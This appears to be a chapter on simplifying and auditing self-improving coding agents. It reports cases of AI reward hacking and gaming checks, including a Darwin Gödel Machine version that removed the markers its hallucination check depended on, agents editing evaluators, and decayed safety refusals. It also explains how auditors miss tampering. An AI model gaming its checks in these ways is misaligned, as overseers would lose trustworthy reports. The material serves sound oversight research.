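The most direct way to shrink a system is to remove one accepted change, test the result and leave the change out if performance is no worse. The next test should start from the shortened version, because two changes may do the same job. In that case, removing either one does no harm but removing both lowers performance, and a team that tested each change separately against the full version would wrongly conclude that both can go.

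Confirming that a deletion is harmless can take many runs. Suppose a team will tolerate an increase in loss of up to 0.001, and the difference between paired training runs has a standard deviation of 0.002. For an 80% chance of confirming a deletion that has no effect, at 95% confidence, the number of pairs is about

(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.002/0.001)² ≈ 25.

Testing whether one change can be removed takes about four hours of five-minute runs, so testing 80 changes one at a time would take two weeks. The team can save time by removing ten changes at once and splitting the group only if the result gets worse.

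A language model can help find code worth deleting, as long as it doesn't make the final decision. *The Order Is the Guarantee* describes a system in which a conventional analysis and a learned model both rank statements for removal, and a verifier tests the proposals. One schedule tries the five highest-ranked conventional proposals first and tries the model's proposals only if all five fail, so a poor suggestion from the model cannot displace a deletion that the conventional method would have found.

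Tests can also make rarely used code look useless. A check for a full disk, for example, will never matter on a test machine with plenty of space. Before deleting such code, a reviewer should read the recorded reason for adding it and, if possible, test the code in the situation it was written for.

The optimiser Lion shows how simple a discovered program can become. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how researchers searched through possible programs for a better way to train neural networks. They simplified the program that the search found, removing operations that made no difference to the results. With typical settings, the final rule is

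c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η · (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

where w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ a setting that pulls weights towards zero. The sign function returns only 1, −1 or 0. A maintainer can see at once that a huge gradient cannot cause a huge step, a property that engineers have to measure in an optimiser stored as a network.

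A short rule such as Lion's is easier to check, and Google has used Lion in its search advertising system. But the researchers also found tasks on which its gains were small or not statistically significant. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises Lion's readability but warns that discovered optimisers need careful testing across model sizes.

### Putting a price on each line

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) tries to keep changes small from the start by letting the agent edit only one file, so that they stay manageable and reviewable. The project also keeps the evaluator fixed and uses few outside packages. Its introduction jokes about a future code base, in its 10,205th generation, that has grown beyond human comprehension.

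The instructions tell the agent that simpler is better. A small improvement is not worth ugly complexity, and removing something without making the results worse is a success. This leaves the agent to decide what counts as small or ugly. A team can make the rule exact by setting a price per line and accepting a change only if

reduction in loss > price × net number of lines added.

With a penalty of 0.0001 loss per line, the rule rejects a change that lowers the loss by 0.001 but adds 20 lines, because the added lines increase the penalty by 0.002. It accepts a 20-line deletion that raises the loss by 0.0005, because the deletion reduces the penalty by 0.002.

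The minimum reduction in loss required for each added line of code is a judgement about future maintenance. It depends on how long the team expects to keep the code, how often somebody will have to read it and how serious a mistake would be. Testing the current version can't settle these questions, but past results can show whether a minimum is reasonable. In one run, Karpathy's agent tried 126 changes in about ten and a half hours and kept 23, which lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. With a minimum of 0.0001 per line, that reduction would justify up to 282 extra lines, nearly half the length of the original script. If the team thinks that is too much code for one night's progress, it should raise the minimum.

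The rule also needs a limit on the total increase in loss. Twenty deletions like the one in the example would remove 400 lines but raise the loss by 0.01, undoing over a third of that night's gain. A per-line threshold therefore does not replace the comparison with a fixed earlier version, which guards against such slow decline, or the tests that separate real gains from noise.

An agent can reduce the line count without simplifying anything by putting several statements on one line, moving settings into a data file, or importing a library. Pelleriti and colleagues found that, of nine types of edit, those adding an outside library were the most likely to raise the score. Such an edit may add only two lines to the script but make the team dependent on thousands of lines it did not write. To prevent this, the team can format the code automatically before counting lines, count every file the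 agent can edit, and add a separate penalty for each new library.

Growth will be harder to control when many agents work at once, which is Karpathy's next aim for autoresearch, according to Fortune (2026). Two agents may solve the same problem in different ways, and each solution may justify the code it adds until the team combines them. The loop should therefore recalculate the penalty for added code after a merge. As with other strict acceptance tests, the team can apply this penalty only when a version is about to enter service, so that the search can still reach improvements that need several edits before they bring any benefit.

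## Auditing changes that corrupt the measurement of progress

In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the highest-scoring version got its score by disabling the check that the score was based on. The experiment began with a fault in the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input grew very long. One such log showed six tests passing, though none had run. Sakana AI reports that these logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had been tested.

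Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault in itself. They scored each version from 0 to 2, averaged over three programming tasks. A version earned up to one point for avoiding invented results and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every model call. To detect invented results, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking function looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating a log.

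Over 150 iterations, two versions stood out. One legitimately scored 1.67, after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried various remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the check relied on, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

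The score did not reveal this, and the comments in the edited code described a tidier, more structured log. The researchers caught it because the archive links every version to its parent and its code changes, so they could read the edit that had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI says the problem was easy to detect in this case. It would have been harder in a version with 80 ancestors. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions could not fully protect the check, because the check depended on markers written by code that the agent could edit.

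### Five roles and seven obligations

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies this kind of edit systematically. *Harness tampering* is a change to the harness that breaks an integrity condition, for example by altering how results are measured or recorded, without making the system more capable. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a long and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

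They describe each case by the part of the harness that fails and the obligation that it breaks. The part is one of five functional roles:

- Execution loads, configures and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns the results of a run into scores or judgements.
- Selection decides which versions to keep, reject or promote.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation supplies versions, records or memory to later iterations.

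The table lists the seven obligations, with an invented example of how a harness might break each one.

| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | A test of accuracy rewards long answers |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The report shows a failed test as a pass |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows the procedure set for it | The harness retries failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
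| Authorisation and access boundaries | The agent stays within its permissions | A training script reads the test answers |
| Protected artefact and state integrity | Protected files and settings stay intact | An edit weakens a protected test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the version and run it names | A new version reports its parent's score |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | An average leaves out the tasks that crashed |

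The edit that saves an accuracy of 1.0 is a recording failure, specifically one of representational fidelity. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are also a recording failure, but a reader could reasonably call them a breach of completeness or of a protected artefact.

An auditor is supposed to decide whether each label applies by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the agent intended or whether the edit helped the new version. This makes the labels easier to apply, but they also cover accidents. A careless edit that drops crashed tasks from an average breaks the same obligation as a deliberate one.

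### Testing auditors with planted edits

Changes from real runs have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted their own edits. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of language model calls. For each change, they recovered the full set of edits and the previous version of every file it modified. GPT 5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, then inserted one to five pairs of new edits.

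The two edits in a pair change the same code for the same apparent purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For instance, both might rewrite the code that averages the scores, but only the bad one leaves out crashed tasks. The same model wrote both, so an auditor cannot succeed just by recognising that model's style. People checked the quality of a subset.

In the easier test, the auditor sees the whole change and judges specified lines, while in the harder test it has to find the bad lines itself, as it would in a real audit. The table gives results for seven of the auditors. The costs are for all 1,801 samples in the harder test.

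| Auditor | Correct on given lines | Bad edits located | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
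| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on planted edits | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy on given lines, where random guessing scored 49.6%. GPT 5.6 Sol located the most bad edits, but it had also written them, which may have helped. Luna located about three quarters at roughly a thirtieth of Sol's price.

Recall, the share of bad edits that an auditor finds, means little on its own. After training, the small Qwen model flagged 83.4% of the bad edits but also 81.2% of the harmless ones, so it barely told them apart. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, but it would save a reviewer very little reading because it would still send them about four fifths of the harmless edits.

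Explaining a bad edit was harder for Luna than finding it. Luna identified the right role for 40.2% of the planted bad edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting the edits it missed as wrong. Among the edits it found, the rates were roughly 54% and 61%.

### What the auditor found in real runs

Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit the published records of four self-improving systems, one iteration at a time. ADAS is the earlier system that designs agents with a fixed improver. They also included ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its harness.

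| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage available |

The last column is an average over runs. To calculate it, the researchers followed the parent links back from the best version and counted the findings still active in its ancestry. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still there at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, so findings had less time to accumulate, and some of AFlow's final versions had none.

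The type of finding also varied by system. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, and recording for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The most common role in ADAS was execution, at 42%, and the most common problem in AFlow was provenance, at 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audit limited to one role or obligation would miss much of the tampering. That conclusion is sensible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because Luna misidentified the role for nearly half of the planted edits it found.

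### How far to trust these rates

The rates are based on a model's flags, not confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the real changes have no verified labels, so the share of flags that were correct cannot be calculated.

False alarms could account for a surprisingly large share. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits. If a change contained 20 edits that looked equally suspicious, and Luna judged each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

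1 − (1 − 0.063)²⁰ ≈ 73%.

This is almost exactly the rate for Hyperagents. The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the harmless planted edits were designed to resemble bad ones and most ordinary edits are easier to clear. But it shows that the share of flagged iterations depends heavily on how much code each iteration changes. False alarms also accumulate over long runs, and a harmless edit that Luna flagged in iteration 5 would count as a persistent finding if it survived to iteration 80.

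The categories are also broad. Half of the findings in Hyperagents concerned procedural integrity, which can cover anything from a falsified test to a skipped step. Many of the "evaluation" findings may concern the agent's internal tests and score tracking rather than its official score, because Zhang and colleagues kept the official evaluation out of hyperagents' reach. Such faults still matter because the meta agent reads its own records when it plans the next edit.

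The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on other tasks are further evidence that its progress could be real even though some of its edits were flagged. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, although the search had never used Polyglot. An agent that had only learned to corrupt its SWE-bench score could not have made this gain. Zhang and colleagues also monitored the code changes and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is compatible with many of Luna's findings, since an edit can break an obligation by accident.

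Luna also misses cases, so the true rate could be higher in some systems. *Auditing Harness Tampering* is good evidence that self-improving systems need audits and that bad edits can survive for a long time, but it doesn't establish that 73.6% of a hyperagent's changes are corrupt.

### What a flag is worth

A reviewer who receives a flag wants to know the chance that it is right, which depends on how common bad edits are. Let p be the share of edits that are bad, r the auditor's recall and f its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

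share of flags that are right = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

Suppose Luna audits 1,000 edits, 100 of them bad, and performs as well as it did on the planted edits. It would flag about 75 of the bad edits and 57 of the 900 harmless ones, so about 57% of its flags would be correct.

If only ten of the 1,000 edits are bad, Luna flags seven or eight of them, along with about 62 harmless ones. Now only about 11% of the flagged edits are bad, and a reviewer has to dismiss about eight harmless edits for every bad one. Luna's error rates are the same as before, but there are many more harmless edits for it to flag by mistake.

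A second auditor could reduce this work. If Sol rechecked every edit that Luna flagged, and their errors were independent, about half of the remaining flags would be right even when only 1% of edits were bad. But the pair would catch only 65% of the bad edits, because each would miss some. Two models from the same company probably make many of the same errors, so the second check would be less useful than this calculation suggests.

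Missed edits accumulate in a similar way. If a system makes five bad edits and Luna misses each independently with a probability of 25.1%, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.749⁵ ≈ 76%.

A report that finds no corrupting edits in a long lineage is therefore weak evidence that there are none. If the five edits use the same trick, the misses are not independent, so Luna may catch all of them or none.

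Performance on planted edits may not carry over to real ones either. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested models on 517 human-verified records of coding runs, covering 54 kinds of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of reward hacks when it judged each run alone and 63% when it could compare several runs. Newer models may do better. The gain from comparison is useful to auditors because they usually have many versions of the same agent. Models also had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.

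### Asking the agent to check itself

A team might try to reduce this work by asking the agent to look for its own shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a Weco AI study for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested this on agents that repeatedly edited code to raise a score. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5. Every combination of model, task and method was run three times, with 100 steps per run.

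The agents saw a public score but not a private one. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the public score measured the speed of a small GPU program in isolation, and the private score measured the speed of training a full model that used the program. On ten puzzles from ALE-Bench, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the complete set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. They found reward hacking in 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results.

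For the self-critique, the model received the history of its search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, the warning was added to its later prompts, but the score stayed the same. The table shows how often hacking occurred when the critique ran after randomly chosen steps or after every improvement in the public score.

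| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-critique reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points with two of the four schedules, but reviewing after every improvement increased hacking on ALE-Bench by more than 20 points. Reviewing 15% of steps helped while 10% and 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so a team should not expect that setting to work elsewhere. The warnings did not change the agent's incentive to hack, because the agent kept code based only on its public score.

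The study's definition includes unintentional failures. For example, a program may run faster on its own but bring no benefit in a full model because something else is the bottleneck, or a puzzle solution may overfit the few public cases. The rates therefore measure how often the search relied on a misleading score, which a maintainer needs to know, but not how often the system cheated deliberately.

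Longer searches made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. But reward hacking fell along the lineage of AIDE², so this worsening is not inevitable. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall.

### When the agent writes its own tests

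An agent's measurements can also fail without any sign of cheating. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could change both its program and its own tests of that program. All 35 final programs, one per model and game, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation.

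Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests that a poor one could pass. Others found a good strategy and later overwrote it, while their tests changed to suit the new program. Rules that only let the tests become stricter did not solve the problem, because a strict test can still cover the wrong situations.

Guo and colleagues give a simple limit on what any such system can do. Let α be the chance that it rejects a good candidate and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

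α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and harmful candidates give to any result the agent can see. Suppose the agent sees only whether a candidate passes its tests, and good candidates pass 98% of the time and harmful ones 95%. TV is 0.03, so the two error rates must add up to at least 97%. Better reasoning about the test results cannot help, because they contain almost no information about the difference.

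One remedy is to compare each proposed version with the current one in a hidden test. The agent cannot see or edit the test and learns only whether the new version passed. With equal numbers of proposals on the game Breakout, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could reject a new version, and 15.4 with the hidden test. Most of the gain in this trial therefore came from being able to keep the old version. In a separate comparison of six models, revealing the hidden scores lowered the average result for five and did not improve it for the sixth.

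### The audit, step by step

The evidence suggests starting with facts that a program can check, using a model to narrow down the rest, and having people review the cases that need judgement. The following procedure assumes a coding agent that edits its own harness.

1. Before the run, list everything the agent must not change. This includes the evaluator, the hidden tasks, the acceptance rule and any logging on which a check depends. Store a clean copy of each outside the agent's reach and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's markers belonged on such a list.

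2. Collect evidence at every iteration. Besides the records needed for tracing faults, keep a log of the files that the agent read or wrote, its calls to the evaluator and the score it reported. Recompute that score with the clean evaluator. The judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, receive a similar package. Store the records where the agent cannot delete them, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did for a team of AI researchers.

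3. Check the protected files and the access log first. These checks are cheap and give direct evidence. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, compared reported scores with trusted ones and treated a mismatch as inconclusive unless a changed evaluator or forbidden file access supported it. Eleven of 240 control runs in an unprotected workspace had a mismatch although the agent had edited nothing. When agents worked freely, half of the runs included an attempt to change the evaluator. Scoring with a protected copy prevented these attempts from succeeding but made the typical run 25% to 31% longer. In scripted attacks, protecting the evaluator did not stop agents from reading test data, so a team has to guard against both.

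4. Test the version on work that differs from its usual tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that hidden tests added little to a model's judgement on short programming problems, where the model was very good at recognising clear cases. Hidden tests appear more useful for larger programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents visible tests of single features and then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the worst gaps between the two sets grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A gap can also have an innocent cause. A compiler that Claude had built under human supervision scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, mainly because nobody had tested whether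 it rejected invalid programs.

5. Have a model audit every change in the ancestry of the version that is about to enter service. Checking only the latest change would miss the early findings that persisted in Hyperagents. Show the auditor other versions for comparison, and plant some matched edits in copies of the team's own changes to measure its recall and false alarms on this system. Use a cheap model for the first pass and a stronger one, preferably from another developer, for its flags. Keep the flags on which the two disagree.

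6. Send the following cases to a person:

   - any change to a protected file or to logging that a check uses, even if the score did not move
   - any flag in the ancestry of a version about to enter service
   - a sudden jump in score, such as a perfect result after two edits
   - a large gap between familiar and new tasks
   - a random sample of changes that nothing flagged.

The person should read the code before the agent's explanation of it, and decide whether the change serves the task's purpose as well as following its rules. As *BenchShield* (2026) makes clear, an agent can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success. The random sample gives a rough limit on what the auditor has missed. If a person reads 60 randomly chosen unflagged changes and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad changes among all the unflagged ones is probably below 5%, at 95% confidence.

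7. When the person confirms a case, find every descendant of the faulty version. Remove the edit from each one that still contains it and measure them all again with the clean evaluator. The false score may also have influenced which parents the system chose, so promising versions that it passed over deserve another look. Then add the case to the planted edits and repeat the audit. Wen and colleagues' AI researchers picked lucky random seeds, exploited accidental patterns in the data and extracted hidden answers from the scoring service. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after people had blocked the old.

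## Judging how far to trust the system

Hospitals that buy self-improving systems and regulators that license them usually cannot inspect every change. They may have only a record of rising scores and an audit that found nothing wrong. This evidence covers only the properties measured, the test conditions and the versions tested. A system that keeps changing can move outside all of these limits while its scores stay good.

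### Safety behaviour that decays unnoticed

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects when agents changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds with its model's weights fixed. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Without its memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. This change would not have been visible in the agent's coding scores.

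The comparison does not show which strategies made the model less likely to refuse. Any long passage of coding advice might have the same effect. A maintainer could check by replacing the memory with unrelated advice of the same length, then restoring the real strategies and removing them one at a time.

Training on self-generated tasks also weakened safety. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All the Absolute-Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe answers after this training. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer routinely avoided phishing sites.

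Self-direction may not be the main cause of these losses. Earlier research cited by Shao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user does not intend this. Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which have not been trained to behave as assistants, so they had less safety behaviour to lose. But a self-training system creates its own data, so people have fewer chances to notice and correct a bad mixture of data.

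An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven language models. In over 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good feedback, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The researchers designed these histories to tempt the models, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often real agents learn such habits. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to this.

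A team can guard against these losses by adding safety tests to its acceptance rule and running them after changes to memory as well as code. But it can only test for the kinds of harm it has thought of.

### A safe change that becomes unsafe

A change can pass every relevant test and still become dangerous later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its permission before every protected action. To save money, it changes its program to store the answer and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permission, which lets somebody higher up withdraw access without changing that number. The changed program then continues to act after losing its permission, while the original still works correctly because it checks every time.

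The researchers reproduced this situation in small programs that language models repeatedly edited to reduce their running costs. Each program passed a full set of tests for four generations. The researchers then added a new way to lose permission, explained it to the editing model and expanded the tests. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under the new conditions. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse work they should have done, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs also all stayed correct, so the failures depended on the edits as well as the new conditions.

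The system could repair these programs, but whether it adopted the repairs depended on which test results it used. In each generation, it chose which program to edit and which to run. The table shows the state of 72 runs six generations after the change. The last column uses combinations of events that the system never encountered.

| Results used to choose the program to edit | Results used to choose the program to run | Unsafe on the expanded tests | Unsafe on new combinations |
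|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| New | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | New | 0 | 2 |
| New | New | 0 | 0 |

Retesting the program that was about to run accounted for nearly all of the difference. In a second study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating its archive. When the search relied on old scores, 22 of 48 runs stayed unsafe through 100 rounds of editing, even though each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. When the researchers updated all the stored scores and let the search continue, all 48 runs had a correct program after 60 rounds. On the new combinations of events, 43 of these programs were still fully correct and three were unsafe.

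A strict acceptance rule can also keep an unsafe program in use. Most such rules, including the one in a Statistical Gödel Machine, keep the current program if its proposed replacement fails, which is a mistake if the current program has failed too. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each of the same 42 unsafe programs. In 14 cases, both proposals failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

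Reverting to the original version can be unsafe, because a change in the rules can make that version wrong too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend *validated rollback*, which runs an earlier version only if it passes the current tests. If no earlier version passes, the system pauses.

Starting from the original can also help with the repair. Three weaker models worked on the 42 unsafe programs for six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the current version each time, compared with one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models left far fewer failures whichever version they edited.

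Systems could still improve their programs under these precautions. In a larger set of runs, systems that used full testing or validated rollback ended with entirely correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. This figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if the team uses a program only briefly.

The tasks suited this approach unusually well because each began with a correct program and an exact statement of what the program could do, and the researchers could record its actions independently. No comparable specification exists for refusing every harmful request, so a team that retests SE-Agent can find lost refusals but cannot show that all of them have been restored.

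### Whether a frozen model has stopped improving

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that outsiders should not be reassured just because a system's language model has not changed. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, and "scaffold" is another word for the harness. They point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so if an agent rewrites its harness between assessments, the new version may go unexamined.

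Their argument starts with a quality score that cannot exceed 1. If the first version scores V₀ and later rounds add gains of η₁, η₂ and so on, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

If the maximum is 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4 in total, so at most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, the best of them may set a ceiling below 1.

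They then suppose that a new harness can enlarge this set while the model stays frozen. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check patches it could not check before. Its score could stay at 0.60 for 50 rounds and then jump to 0.75 with the new script. The total gain still stays within the limit, but someone who inspected the system at round 50 would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped improving.

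The argument depends on two assumptions, and the researchers prove neither. One is that changing the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gains with a frozen model are consistent with this but do not prove it. Its first agent already had a shell and could in principle have written any program, so the later tools may only have made good changes easier to find. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cannot measure the set directly, so they propose holding the model fixed, adding one capability at a time to the harness, and counting how many tasks the agent can solve when given many attempts. They have not run this experiment.

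The other assumption is that a frozen model can improve only up to some limit, whatever harness it builds. Robeyns and colleagues' agent, which improved at programming but barely at mathematics and science, seems to have reached such a limit. But a harness can call a stronger model or start a training run that produces one. The original weights would then be unchanged, but the system would be relying on somebody else's weights or new ones. The limit could also be too high to be reassuring.

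The evidence does not settle whether improvement levels off because the models are frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had Claude models revise their solutions to 55 software problems, and the gains soon shrank towards zero. In 401 development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also declined from commit to commit. The same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so frozen models may not be the cause.

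Their practical advice does not depend on these assumptions. SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points with the same weights, so an auditor who checked only the weights would have missed the change. Most of the methods Zhou and colleagues catalogued also leave the weights unchanged. But the paper's title understates the role of the weights, because self-training damaged safety by changing them. Auditors should therefore record the exact combination of weights, harness, prompts, memory and tools that an audit covers, and a change to any of them should trigger at least a partial retest.

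### Choosing independent auditors

A system cannot provide independent evidence about itself. Agents have written tests that their own poor programs passed, and asking them to look for their own shortcuts gave inconsistent results. Checking the system with several other models helps only if they make different mistakes.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured this on the same 55 software problems. Their 30 workers were repeated runs of two Claude models with three kinds of feedback. On average, a worker failed 35.6% of the problems. If all the problems had been equally hard and the failures independent, at least half of the workers would have failed the same problem only about 7.5% of the time. At least half failed on 23 of the 55 problems, or 42%, and there was at least one problem that all 30 failed.

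Fixing software is a different task from auditing it, but shared blind spots probably matter in both. The study did not test models from different companies, so it doesn't show how much a mixed panel would help. A team can measure this for its own auditors by planting known faults and counting how many auditors miss each one. A majority vote will miss any fault that at least half of the auditors miss. Finding a fault that they all miss requires another kind of evidence, such as a human review or a record of what the system did.

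The records used to judge a system should come from outside it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues logged the effects of each program's actions separately from anything the program reported. Someone auditing a customer service agent should read the payment company's record of refunds before the agent's account of them. If the agent has learned to give refunds that nobody requested, the payments will appear in that record however the agent describes them.

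### Approving changes before they happen

Some regulators already deal with products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorise some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and if the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

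In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together. The combined assessment is relevant to a problem Feng and colleagues studied, in which approved updates that each make a system slightly worse add up to a slow decline. The plan can include automatic updates, but the device must keep its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

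The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. A provider must assess whether a system meets the law's requirements before putting it on the market, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

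Under Article 15 of the Act, if a system continues to learn, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The spam filter that hides invoices, and so receives fewer corrections about them, is a harmless example of this feedback loop. In a system that screens job applicants, the same loop could repeatedly exclude a group of people.

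Whether a manufacturer can describe a change in advance depends on what the system may alter. The spam filter's weekly program is easy to assess because it can choose only among three step sizes, and a regulator can examine all three. A device that retrains on new data with a fixed procedure is harder to assess because nobody knows its future weights, but the plan can state which data the device will use, how it will train and what tests each new version must pass.

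An agent that edits its own code may make a change that nobody foresaw when writing the plan. The manufacturer can still describe limits on such changes, including which files the agent may edit, which actions it can never take, and how far performance may fall below the original. The regulator would, in effect, approve an acceptance rule and a set of limits. A plan that allowed any edit that passed the tests would probably not meet the FDA's request for specific modifications. It would also have allowed the stored permission check in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' example.

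Even precisely described boundaries can contain unsafe versions of the system. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's theorem gives a guarantee for every version in a fixed family, but an ordinary agent harness would need hundreds of millions of test tasks for that guarantee to be useful. The manufacturer can instead ask the regulator to approve a much smaller family, such as changes to the wording of prompts, and apply again when the system needs a wider range of changes.

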